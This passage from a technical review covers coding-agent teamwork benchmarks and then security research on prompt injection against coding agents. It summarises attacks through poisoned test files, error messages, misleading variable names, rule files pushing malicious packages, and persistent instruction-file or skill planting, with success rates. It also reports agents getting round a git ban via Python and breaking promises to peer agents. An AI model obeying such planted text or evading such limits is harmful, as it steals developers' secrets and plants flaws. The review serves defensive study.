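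| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times |

The gains from using several agents are all in the same direction but small compared with the noise. Two identical runs on one ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average with GPT-5.6 Sol. More than half of the gain with GPT-6.1 Sol came from a single program, on which one agent scored 13.0% and the group 87.7%. When Lyu and colleagues compared the scores at equal cost, the single agent matched or beat the group. Sub-agents cut the average run on NL2Repo from 27 minutes to 19.

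Lyu and colleagues tried to find out what sub-agents contribute on hard tasks. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, sub-agents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 8.8 points on average and nearly quadrupled the cost. The single agent tended to stop as soon as its own checks passed, and those checks were narrow. For example, one agent rebuilding a database tool never tested it with a database. The researchers therefore added one sentence to a single agent's instructions, telling it to try out the reference program's whole interface before writing anything and to check every recorded behaviour before finishing. This raised the score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%. On one task, which involved a database schema tool called atlas, the added sentence raised the single agent's score from 47% to 75%, compared with 77% for sub-agents.

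Much of the apparent benefit of teamwork therefore came from checking more. The sentence did little for the two later models. GPT-6.1 Sol already works longer before it stops, and on the 16 hard tasks it gained only 2.8 points from sub-agents. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the benefit shrinks as models improve. But among the ten hard tasks in their other sample, a random draw, the median gain rose from 2.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.4 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Neither trend is secure, because each task was run so few times.

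Sub-agents also start with an empty history. To test whether this helps, Lyu and colleagues let single agents work on three hard programs for 8 to 12 hours, until progress slowed. The researchers then either resumed the session, with its compacted history, or started a new one on the same code and cleared its context every three hours. The new sessions made faster progress over the first hour in all six comparisons, but the resumed session eventually caught up in five. In the sixth, the resumed agent spent its first hour on the one open item in its notes, while the new agents read the manual and tested a wide range of features.

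A third difference is in the code itself. For delta, a program that displays differences between files, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent put all 7,728 lines in one file. The group wrote 22 files and scored clearly higher, even at equal cost. Groups also broke working code more often and more severely than single agents did. On a compiler called solar, the group's main agent added an error check that rejected any string followed by a line break, as in every import line. It then ran 27 checks but missed the bug because they all used one-line programs. The group finished about 20 points behind the single agent, mostly because of tests that the group had never passed.

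In an extra run on an interpreter for the language Lua, the main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine libraries to a sub-agent. No agent was responsible for building the connection between the core and two of the libraries, and 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed depended on that connection.

A smaller replication with Opus 5.5 in Claude Code had similar results. Sub-agents raised the average on ten ProgramBench tasks from 90.7% to 95.5% at about three times the cost, but didn't help on ten NL2Repo tasks.

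### Agents with separate requests

In the experiments described so far, one agent knew the whole task and divided it. Developers who share a codebase may instead each send an agent to do something different. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks of this kind, built from 12 open-source libraries. Two agents each get one feature to add. The features are compatible but usually require changes to the same code. The agents work in separate containers and can message each other at any time. A program then merges their changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts, and runs the tests for both features.

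With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pairs succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent given both features. Messages between the agents reduced merge conflicts but didn't raise the success rate. Khatua and colleagues found that agents left direct questions unanswered, sent information too late to be useful and broke explicit promises about what they would change.

The single agent in CooperBench could read both requests, which gave it an advantage besides working alone. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) separated these two factors using 155 pairs of requests. In a complementary pair, the two changes must agree on a shared interface. In a contradictory pair, the obvious implementations clash, but a joint solution exists. For example, one request adds a choice of fields to a function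 and another adds compact output, and both agents use the same argument position for their new option. Two separate parameters would satisfy both requests.

The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code satisfied both requests, on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs.

| Who did the work | Contradictory | Complementary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
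| An orchestrator with both requests and a sub-agent for each | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two in parallel, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two in parallel, able to exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two in parallel, with messages and the other's request | 56% | 83% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |

What each agent knew mattered more than the number of agents. An orchestrator that knew both requests did nearly as well as one agent, and so did parallel agents that could read each other's request. The drop for agents unaware of each other's request also appeared with three open-weight models, each in two harnesses, where the average fell from 60% to 19% on contradictory pairs and from 72% to 53% on complementary ones. The orchestrator did worse with those models, at 46% on contradictory pairs.

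Messages should have let the agents share the missing information, and the agents mostly wrote about the right things. In 59% of contradictory conversations, they reached a concrete agreement on names, interfaces or who would edit what. But recipients never read about a third of the messages, and read only 21–23% before making their first edit. When Mediratta and colleagues gave each agent the other's request, the agents named an owner for the disputed code in 85% of contradictory conversations, and runs with a named owner succeeded more often than those without (61% against 29%).

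Having agents work in turn costs about as much as having them work in parallel, but the second agent has to wait for the first. Working in turn goes better when the second agent sees only the current code. Agents that could also see the edit history overwrote their predecessor's work in 30% of handovers, compared with 15% for those that couldn't, apparently because they mistook changes made under another name for failed attempts at their own task.

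These pairs were all designed to conflict, so the results don't show how often real work conflicts. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) also looked for conflicts in real projects. They give an example that could come from the online shop. One agent speeds up price lookups by keeping recent prices in a cache, and changes the existing update function to clear outdated entries. Another agent, unaware of the cache, adds a function that updates many prices at once without clearing the outdated entries. Each change works alone and the two merge cleanly, but the shop goes on charging 100 for a product that now costs 80.

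Xia and colleagues took 417 pairs of related changes that developers of Django, a Python web framework, had already accepted, and had agents based on a GPT-5-class model redo each change separately. They counted only tests that passed with either change alone but failed with both, and found such a failure in one of 834 runs. They then built tasks in which a scripted change altered one of 12 Django helper functions while a GPT-5.5 agent wrote code that used the old version, and 105 of 108 runs failed. A short, accurate message about the finished change prevented failure in 82% of the runs.

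Ordinary practice probably falls between the two results, which are far apart. The Django history has unusually few conflicts because accepted changes have been through review and Xia and colleagues had also discarded pairs that conflicted textually. The constructed tasks were designed to conflict. The study found interference in most of these constructed tasks but not in most of the Django ones, although Mediratta and colleagues cite it as finding interference in most tasks. Xia and colleagues reached the figure of one in 834 after changing how they tested. At first they had tested each change alone on its own tests and the merged code on both sets, so a change that broke the other task's tests by itself looked like a failure of coordination.

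### A compiler and a port

Large groups look better in industrial reports. In one that Lyu and colleagues cite, 16 Claude agents working in parallel wrote a 100,000-line C compiler that can build a bootable Linux kernel. Another describes porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust with about 50 agent workflows.

Reports like these can show that something is possible. For example, a compiler that builds Linux is good evidence that parallel agents can make the parts of a very large program work together at least once. Without a control group, though, the reports can't show that 16 agents did better than one agent would have with the same budget and tests. They also don't give a success rate, because companies have little reason to write about projects that failed. The people who set up the tests and divided the work may also deserve much of the credit.

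The reports are nevertheless compatible with the experiments, because the projects had a working program to check against, which most of the experimental tasks lacked. The compiler's agents could compare their output with that of GCC, an established C compiler, and a port starts from a program whose behaviour the new version should match. Using sub-agents improved results more on hard tasks than on easy ones in ProgramBench, which also provides a reference program, but not in NL2Repo, which provides none.

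Both projects were also large enough to occupy many agents, and all the agents worked toward a single goal. Nobody had to reconcile requests from developers who didn't know about each other. Repairing the shop's product page is too small a task to divide this way, and each step depends on the previous step's result.

A group of agents may be worth using for its speed alone if the budget allows. In the longest runs by Lyu and colleagues, groups usually scored higher than a single agent after the same number of hours, even where the single agent scored higher for the same money. A company that wants a compiler soon may reasonably pay several times as much to have a group build it.

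## Why tool access turns text into a security risk

In the experiments so far, nobody planted text to mislead the agents, but somebody might on a real project. An agent acts with its user's access, so anyone who can write text the agent reads may be able to use that access without stealing a password or finding a bug in any program.

What an attacker can do depends partly on how closely someone supervises the agent. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) defines six levels of autonomy, from 0 (a completion tool) to 5 (an agent that starts its own maintenance work), and singles out levels 3 and 4 as important for security. At level 3 the agent begins to run commands, so a mistake can affect the developer's machine. At level 4 a person reviews only the finished result, so a mistake can reach shared systems before anyone checks it.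 The same product can work at different levels, depending on how the developer uses it.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Ordinary software can keep instructions apart from data. When a customer types into an online shop's search box, the shop's program can send the database a fixed query with a separate slot for the customer's words. The database treats anything in that slot only as text to search for. Without that separation, a customer could type a database command into the box and the database might run it, an attack known as SQL injection.

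A language model has no separate slot for data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so it has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. Developers can make attacks harder by marking outside text as data or training the model to give it less weight. But he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as separate slots fixed SQL injection.

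Code repositories make the problem worse, because their documentation is full of legitimate instructions. A README often includes steps for installing packages and running a setup script, and an agent that ignored them all couldn't build the project. Jha and colleagues point out that hostile text can do harm without containing an instruction. If an agent looks for an example of how to check login tokens and finds a plausible but insecure one, it may copy the flaw throughout the codebase. They call this context poisoning, and the result usually looks like an ordinary bug.

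### The confused deputy

Programs misused their authority on behalf of the wrong person long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler on a commercial computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory to record usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

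The compiler was a deputy for both the company and the user. The company gave it permission to write in the directory, and the user gave it the file name, but it had no way to tell the operating system whose authority it was using for which file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it.

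A coding agent that reads a stranger's issue and runs commands under the developer's account is in a similar position to the compiler. The compiler could be fixed because its code handled the statistics file and the user's output file in separate places, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. In a model, the developer's and the stranger's instructions are mixed in one history. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Capabilities can still limit which files an agent can access, but they can't ensure that it uses those files for the right person.

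David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule came out of an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A customer who reports the crash on the shop's product page has no right to change the shop's code, so under a strict reading an agent that has read the report shouldn't have that right either. The agent could still write a fix in a container with no secrets, but a developer would have to decide whether to merge it.

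### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", names three properties that together leave an agent open to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can use the untrusted content to tell the agent which private data to collect and where to send it. Removing any one of the three properties prevents this kind of theft.

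Ordinary coding tools supply all three.

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shell | Files, environment variables, saved logins | Output of programs and tests | Any command that uses the network |
| File reader | Source code and settings | READMEs, code comments, dependencies | None |
| Web fetcher | Usually none | Web pages | The address it requests, which can contain data |
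| Package installer | Anything that installation scripts can read | Package descriptions and scripts | Connections that the scripts open |
| MCP server for a code host | Private repositories | Issues and comments from strangers | Comments and pull requests |

An agent with only the file reader and the web fetcher already has the full combination, although neither tool looks dangerous. In Willison's own example, a single service provides it. GitHub's MCP server could read issues that anyone had filed, read private repositories, and open pull requests that could leak the contents of those repositories.

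Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) point out in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* that the private data can include the key the agent uses to log in to its model provider. To protect that key, the developer has to hide it from the agent, even though the agent uses it.

Willison thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the three capabilities to remove, because an agent without private data or outside text is much less useful. For a coding agent, though, the restriction has to cover every program the agent starts. In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, a collection of his blog posts, Willison imagines a package whose documentation includes an instruction to run a helper program before the tests. The agent runs it as it would any routine command, without using its own web tool, but the helper is malicious and sends out whatever data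 it can find.

### Harms that need fewer parts

The trifecta covers only the theft of data, as Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, acknowledges. Other attacks need less.

| Harm | What the agent needs besides exposure to hostile text |
| --- | --- |
| Stealing a key | Access to the key and a way to send it out |
| Deleting files | Permission to delete or overwrite them |
| Planting a flaw in the code | Permission to edit code that people will use |
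| Turning off permission prompts | Permission to edit the agent's own settings |
| Misleading the developer | Nothing more |

Planted code can also carry out a theft that the agent couldn't. Suppose the shop's agent works in a container with no network access and no secrets, and an attacker's text leads it to add a few lines to a test file. When continuous integration later runs the tests, those lines have access to the network and the deployment key. Anyone checking for the trifecta therefore has to trace where the agent's output is used, as well as list the agent's tools.

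Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to cover damage as well as theft. It lists three properties: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these in any session unless it is supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

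Willison welcomed the change but objected to a diagram in which Meta had labelled every pair of properties "safe". He pointed out that an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" includes anything that matters for the user's security, so an agent without access to such systems can only change things that don't matter for that security. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, the shop's repository is a sensitive system, and an agent that can plant code in it has all three properties. This resolves much of the disagreement, but developers can't apply the rule without judging which of their systems are sensitive.

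One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that works on a company's production systems. It avoids untrusted content by filtering everything it reads by author. A company can do this with its own employees' code, but a maintainer of a public project can't if the agent has to handle strangers' issues. Meta also suggests that an agent could read the web first and then lose its outside connections before it opens internal systems. Any hostile text from the web would still be in its history, so the agent would also have to lose the ability to change those systems.

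### How small risks add up

An agent that usually ignores hostile text may still be risky if it reads a great deal of it. Let $q$ be the share of documents that carry an attack, $s$ the share of those attacks that the agent obeys, $n$ the number of documents it reads in a session and $m$ the number of sessions. If every document is an independent draw, the chance of at least one successful attack is

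$$P = 1 - (1 - qs)^{nm}.$$

In a hypothetical case, one document in 10,000 contains an attack, the agent follows 20% of the attacks it reads, and it reads 50 documents per session. The chance of at least one successful attack is then about 0.1% in one session and about 63% over 1,000 sessions. Twenty developers who each start ten sessions a day reach 1,000 sessions in a working week.

The risk over 1,000 sessions depends heavily on $s$. It is about 5% if the agent obeys 1% of the attacks and about 98% if it obeys 84%. Measured rates range from 0 of 720 attempts in a test Anthropic commissioned to 84% for one kind of attack through instruction files.

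The assumption of independence is also wrong, because attackers choose their targets. Suppose the same number of hostile documents all go to 1% of projects. In those projects, one document in 100 carries an attack, so the risk is almost 10% in a single session and close to certainty within 100 sessions. The other 99% of projects face no risk. The average number of successful attacks is unchanged, but the 63% figure no longer applies to any project.

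Attackers also reuse texts that work. Suppose they all copy the same text, which has a 20% chance of always working on a given agent and an 80% chance of never working. Almost every project will encounter the text within 1,000 sessions, so each project's risk is about 20% instead of 63%. But if the text works, it will work against nearly every project, which is far worse for the agent's maker than separate incidents spread over time.

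An attacker can improve those odds by installing the agent, testing many texts in private and publishing only one that works. If the agent obeys that text every time, the risk in the example rises to 0.5% a session and 99% over 1,000 sessions. A hostile instruction file is even more effective, because the harness loads it in every session.

### What a sub-agent should be allowed to do

Suppose the shop is moving to a new version of its payment library, and the orchestrator sends a sub-agent to read the library's documentation online. If the sub-agent inherits all of the orchestrator's permissions, it can use the shell, the cloud-storage key and the network, so a malicious page can get it to steal the key immediately. If the sub-agent can only fetch pages from the library's site and send back a report, the same page can do little more than influence the report.

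The narrower version follows the principle of least privilege: each program gets only the access its task requires. Hardy's capabilities are one way to apply this principle. The orchestrator would give the sub-agent the right to read certain files along with the request to read them, and the sub-agent would have no other rights.

Harness makers have a reason to let sub-agents inherit all permissions, because nobody can always foresee what a task will need. When the agent in the shop example repaired the product page, it learned from a failed test that it also had to edit the page template. A sub-agent with permission to edit only `average_rating` would have had to stop and ask for more. If it asks often, the user goes back to approving requests without reading them. Narrow permissions therefore suit clearly bounded tasks, such as looking something up, better than open-ended repairs.

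The limits have to cover what an agent can access as well as which commands it can run. Vyskočil and colleagues mention reports of agents that got around a ban on the `git` command by calling git's functions from a Python script. A sub-agent without the repository's credentials can't push changes to it either way.

Even a well-confined sub-agent sends its report to an agent with more power. Suppose one of the documentation pages is a wiki that anyone can edit, and an attacker has added an instruction to run a certain migration program before upgrading. The sub-agent reports, "Before upgrading, run the migration program." The orchestrator receives a plausible finding from its own sub-agent, with no sign that it came from a stranger. Because the orchestrator has the shell and the key, it has become the confused deputy.

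Narrow permissions still help in this case, because the attack has to get past two models instead of one. But the summary may be more convincing than the original page, which might have looked out of place. Under the rule about dropping privileges, the summary would count as untrusted text no matter which agent wrote it, so the harness would have to track its source. The orchestrator could also ask for an answer in a fixed form, such as a version number, which leaves no room for an instruction, although the answer could still be wrong.

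### Comparing the threat taxonomies

Several research groups have tried to catalogue these risks. Goel proposes six classes, including prompt injection, inherited authority and harmful combinations of harmless steps. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) covers only prompt injection, but in more detail. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on skills, while Jha and colleagues try to cover everything from the first prompt to the deployed software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, covers only failures that arise between agents.

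| Taxonomy | What it sorts by | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goel | How the agent comes to do more than it should | 6 classes |
| Maloyan and Namiot | How an attack arrives, what form it takes and whether it lasts or spreads | 3 dimensions |
| Li and colleagues | How a skill gains trust, what it does once active and how the effects spread | 7 categories, 19 scenarios |
| Jha and colleagues | Which part of the system the threat affects | 9 classes, 21 threats |
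| Reid and colleagues | Whether one organisation, several or nobody governs the agents | 3 tiers |

These papers would describe the same attack differently. For example, a skill on a public marketplace might be advertised as an image compressor but also contain an instruction to upload the user's environment variables. In Goel's terms, this is prompt injection combined with leaked authority, which suggests keeping credentials out of the environment. Li and colleagues would also call it a supply-chain compromise, and an abuse of consent because the user approved the skill once and it kept its permissions. That suggests reviewing skills before publication and asking for approval more than once. For Jha and colleagues, the attack crosses one trust boundary when the agent takes in the skill and another when it calls a tool, and a defence could be placed at either. Reid and colleagues' analysis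 would add little unless the stolen data or the instruction passed to another agent.

The number of categories doesn't measure the danger, since each group divides the subject differently. The counts are also sometimes unreliable. Maloyan and Namiot list 42 attack techniques and 18 defences in their abstract, but 31 and 12 in the text. They also state that 73% of tested platforms fail to enforce at least one trust boundary, although their paper is a literature review and they ran no tests of their own.

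A taxonomy can show that a path exists from a stranger's text to a harmful action. The agent's permissions may be enough evidence, and a single working demonstration proves it. Goel tested a small agent based on GPT-5.1 in four risky scenarios, with and without simple defences, for 80 runs in total. Without defences, the agent behaved unsafely in at least some runs of every scenario, which confirms that those paths exist. Measuring how often attackers use a path would require counting attacks on agents in ordinary use. Li and colleagues go part of the way by labelling each scenario with the strength of the public evidence for it, but these labels don't show how often attacks happen.

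Their comparison of skills with older ways of extending a model gives no rate, but it shows which protections disappeared. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024, ran on the plugin maker's servers, could perform only the operations they had declared, and went through a review before publication. MCP servers still declare their operations, but they may run on the user's machine, and nobody has to review them. A skill's author doesn't have to make a binding declaration of what the skill will access.

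Some of the remaining risk depends on where the skill runs. According to Li and colleagues, a skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API, but in Claude Code it has the user's full access unless the user turns on the isolation that Claude Code now offers. Isolation limits the damage, but neither the user nor a checking tool can tell whether the limits are tight enough for a particular skill, because its author never had to state what access it needs.

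## Experiments that attack a single coding agent

Researchers estimate how often an agent obeys hostile text by attacking it themselves. Suppose they want to know whether a stranger's README could make the shop's agent leak the cloud-storage key. They copy the repository into a fresh container, replace the real key with a fake one that appears nowhere else, and add the hostile text to the README. Then they give the agent an ordinary task, such as repairing the product page. They run a server that stands in for the attacker's, and count the attack as successful only if the fake key arrives there. They then reset the container and repeat the test, because the same agent may obey the text in one run and ignore it in the next.

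The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the attack succeeds. Careful researchers also check whether the agent finished the real task, since an agent that refused all work would be useless but have an attack success rate of zero. They also run the agent without the hostile text to measure how often it does what the attacker wants anyway, such as writing insecure code.

In an early study, *Your AI, My Shell* (2025), Liu, Zhao and colleagues put malicious instructions into rule files, the instruction files of AI code editors. The editors ran the attacker's commands in up to 84% of attempts, but that maximum doesn't describe a typical attack. Experiments from 2026 use newer models and also hide malicious instructions in other places. Attack success rates in these experiments range from 0% to 100%, sometimes for the same agent.

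### How the user's request changes the risk

Most experiments vary the attacker's text and keep the user's request fixed. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the attack fixed and varied the task, the wording of the request and the skills or rules available to the agent. They hid a secret-stealing script in copies of 20 real repositories. The experiment consisted of 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4, which could act without asking for approval.

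| Task | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% |

Each rate comes from about 480 runs, so chance can't explain the gap between running tests and fixing a bug.

The script is in a test file (or, for installation, in a build file) and runs when the agent runs that file, so the attack doesn't have to persuade the model of anything. A developer who typed the test command by hand would lose the same secret. Agents opened the poisoned file in 72% of the test runs, and the attack succeeded in 51% of those. In about a sixth of the successful attacks, the agent ran the script without ever having opened the file.

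The experiment therefore mostly measures whether an agent inspects code before running it. Agents warned the user in 31% of the installation runs but in only 8% of the test runs. An agent installing axios, a widely used JavaScript library, read the build file, noticed a suspicious script and warned the user before running it. When the task was to run the axios tests, the agent read the poisoned test file, mistook it for part of the test setup and carried on. The attack often failed against agents fixing a bug because they never ran the poisoned file.

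Running the tests was also the riskiest task for Codex with GPT-5.5, OpenCode with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, although Claude Code had the lowest rates overall. This is a problem for developers, because running the tests sounds like one of the safest requests. An agent may also run them without being asked, as the shop's agent did in turn 4.

The wording of the request mattered less. Zhu and colleagues collected real prompts from social media, grouped them into 15 styles and chose the three that differed most from the baseline in a preliminary attack test. Very terse requests cut the odds of a successful attack by 29%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 49%. This reduction is more likely to be partly due to chance because the styles were chosen for their preliminary results.

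### Instructions in error messages

The shop's product page may depend on a service that another team runs. When a request to that service fails, the agent reads the error message to find out why. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls such a service and writes instructions into its error messages. The attacker has no access to the developer's machine, so they need the agent to carry out the harmful action there.

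The researchers chose ten such actions, which included revealing the machine's network address, sending a fake login key to an outside server and installing an unwanted package. They built the same small to-do application in four programming languages and tested five models in mini-swe-agent, with 15 runs for each combination of action, language and model. The attack succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 runs, or 94.8%.

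To find out how much of this was due to delivering the text through an error message, they put the texts for three of the actions, word for word, in two other places. The task always directed the agent to the place containing the text, so the agent always read it.

| Where the agent found the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A debugging document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log file | 35.6% | 57.8% |
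| A live error message | 93.3% | 97.8% |

A likely reason is that the agent reads the error message when it is looking for a way to get past the failure, and the attacker's instruction appears to offer one. A low success rate for instructions in a README is therefore weak evidence that instructions in program output will also fail. Developers can't have the agent ignore error messages, because it needs them to fix code.

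On commercial products the attack worked less often. With GPT-5.4-mini, the rate on the Python application fell from 84.7% in mini-swe-agent to 61.3% in Codex. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 it fell from 98.0% to 58.7% in Claude Code. These averages hide very large differences between actions:

| Action | Codex | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reveal the network address | 100% | 100% |
| Delete the record of what the agent did | 100% | 100% |
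| Send a login key to an outside server | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| Send an API key to an outside server | 86.7% | 53.3% |
| Reveal details of local accounts | 13.3% | 0% |
| Loosen a file's permissions | 0% | 0% |
| Let the attacker's key log in | 0% | 0% |

The products resisted the last three actions at least partly because of the wording of the attacker's texts, not the actions themselves. Those texts openly named sensitive commands or files. When Fu and colleagues rewrote them in vaguer language with the same goal, the rates rose to between 33% and 73% on Codex and to 40% for each action on Claude Code. With the new texts, the averages over all ten actions would be about 75% on Codex and 71% on Claude Code.

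The application was tiny, and the researchers don't expect the same rates in production systems. Even a result of zero is uncertain with only 15 runs per action, because an attack that works 18% of the time would fail all 15 in about one experiment out of twenty.

### Whether the real task still gets done

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured completed work as well as successful attacks. The study used the model DeepSeek V4 Pro to write the tasks and attacks and to build the imitation websites and files they required. Thirty of the test cases are ordinary injections, in which the injected text and the resulting harm both occur in the same session.

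| | Attack succeeded | Real task completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 23.3% | 70.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7% | 36.7% |

Seven attacks succeeded against Codex and five against Claude Code, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% intervals for the success rates run from about 12% to 41% for Codex and from 7% to 34% for Claude Code. The gap in completed work is larger, with Codex finishing 21 tasks and Claude Code 11. Because all these runs took place under attack, the completion rates don't show whether Claude Code stopped out of caution, was sidetracked by the hostile text or would have failed the tasks anyway.

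The choice of cases also affects the rates. Li and colleagues kept only cases where the attack had already worked on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, running DeepSeek V4 Pro. In effect, they tested whether attacks that work on one agent also work on another. Many of the tasks are office work, such as filing expenses or updating a calendar, but some involve setting up or deploying software.

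### Getting the agent to write unsafe code

An attacker may prefer to get a flaw into the software the agent is writing rather than attack the developer's machine. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *NameTrap* by changing only the names of variables and functions, without planting any instructions.

Suppose the shop's developer borrows an unfinished file for displaying reviews from a public project and asks the agent to complete it. The attacker has renamed the variables to suggest that the reviews have already passed a safety check. The agent then puts the reviews into the page unchecked, and a script hidden in one can run in other customers' browsers. The borrowed file contains no flaw and no command, so a check for either would find nothing.

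The researchers took Python files from 31 popular projects and deleted the lines that a security scanner flagged, leaving gaps for an agent to fill. They kept a file only if none of ten attempts to complete it produced the target flaw. An agent working for the attacker then renamed things for up to ten rounds, running a trial completion after each round and stopping once a trial produced the flaw. Fresh sessions of the agent under test completed the resulting files, and an attack counted as successful if a scanner found the target flaw.

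Six harnesses running the same 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen 3.5, wrote the flaw in 22.5% to 56.0% of attempts. The rate was 23.8% for Codex, 25.0% for Claude Code and 56.0% for Aider, an open-source harness. When three of the harnesses ran GPT-5.4-mini instead, the rate was only 5% to 12%.

The comparison with other kinds of renaming is more informative than these rates. Averaged over the six harnesses, the attacker's names produced the flaw in 31.1% of the completions that the scanner could read, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral ones. The attacker's choice of names therefore adds about 19 percentage points over random names. The unchanged files count as 0% because the researchers kept only files that produced no flaw in ten attempts, which doesn't prove that those files are safe. A scanner's warning is also weaker evidence than a working exploit.

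### Getting the agent to choose a malicious package

Models sometimes invent the name of a package that doesn't exist. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, tried to make agents use a specific package that the attacker has already published. The attacker adds a passage to an otherwise useful instruction file and shares the file online. An agent that loads the file then uses the attacker's package in place of a well-known one.

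The researchers built harmless imitations of the packages and put them on a private copy of Python's package registry. They didn't install the imitations in advance, so the agent had to fetch them itself. Their main experiment ran OpenHands with five open-weight models of 7 to 31 billion parameters on tasks from a benchmark of short Python programs.

The agents imported the wrong package in 79.29% of cases on average, and the finished program ran it in 67.68%. The first rate covers only tasks on which the agent chose the right package without an attack, and the second only those on which its program also worked. Without these restrictions, an agent that could never have written the program would count as having resisted the attack.

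These rates are high, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers developed the text on the same harness and model they then attacked, and all five models are far smaller than the ones most people use in Codex or Claude Code. This kind of attack also works only if the developer downloads a stranger's instruction file, which people do because writing a good one takes time.

### Attacks that last beyond one session

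A hostile web page normally affects only the session in which the agent reads it. But if the agent copies an instruction from the page into its own instruction file, the attack carries over to every later session. Li and colleagues tested the two stages of such an attack separately. In one set of cases, the instruction file starts clean, and the attacker tries to insert malicious content into it or have the agent install a malicious skill. In the other, the file is already compromised or the skill already installed, and the researchers check whether it leads to harm during an unrelated task. Each rate in the table comes from 30 cases.

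| Step | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent adds the attacker's text to its instruction file | 76.7% | 43.3% |
| Agent installs a malicious skill | 53.3% | 10.0% |
| Text already in the instruction file leads to harm | 63.3% | 13.3% |
| Skill already installed leads to harm | 66.7% | 30.0% |

Averaged over instruction files and skills, planting the text and causing harm with it later each succeed 65.0% of the time on Codex. On Claude Code, planting succeeds 26.7% of the time and the later harm 21.7%. These rates are well above those for the one-session cases, especially on Codex. A complete attack needs both steps to succeed. If the two were independent, an attack through the instruction file would succeed about 49% of the time on Codex and 6% on Claude Code. These estimates cover only one later session, and the planted text could cause harm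 in each new session.

In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) found that deliberately bad coding advice in an instruction file had much less effect. (Their "memory files" are CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, called instruction files here.) For each of 12 kinds of weakness, they wrote a mild and a forceful version of a file that presented leaving out safety checks as good engineering. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and OpenCode with two open-weight models then completed 36 tasks in C and C++ with each version and with no file. The code counted as secure if it compiled and no longer crashed on an input known to crash the original program.

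The bad advice changed the share of secure code by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and the share rose in four of the six comparisons. In 30 of 204 pairs of runs on the same task, one with a file and one without, only one run produced secure code. That run had the file in 15 pairs and lacked it in the other 15, the split expected by chance alone.

This is the closest these experiments come to a negative result, but the evidence is weak. Each agent did each task once per condition, and a change of fewer than six tasks could be chance, so the experiment would probably have missed a file that made one task in ten insecure. The contrast with the renamed variables may also come from how the two groups chose their attacks. Chang and colleagues kept only files that had already produced a flaw in a trial, while Santos de Moura and colleagues used the same advice for every task with a given weakness,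 whether or not it worked there.

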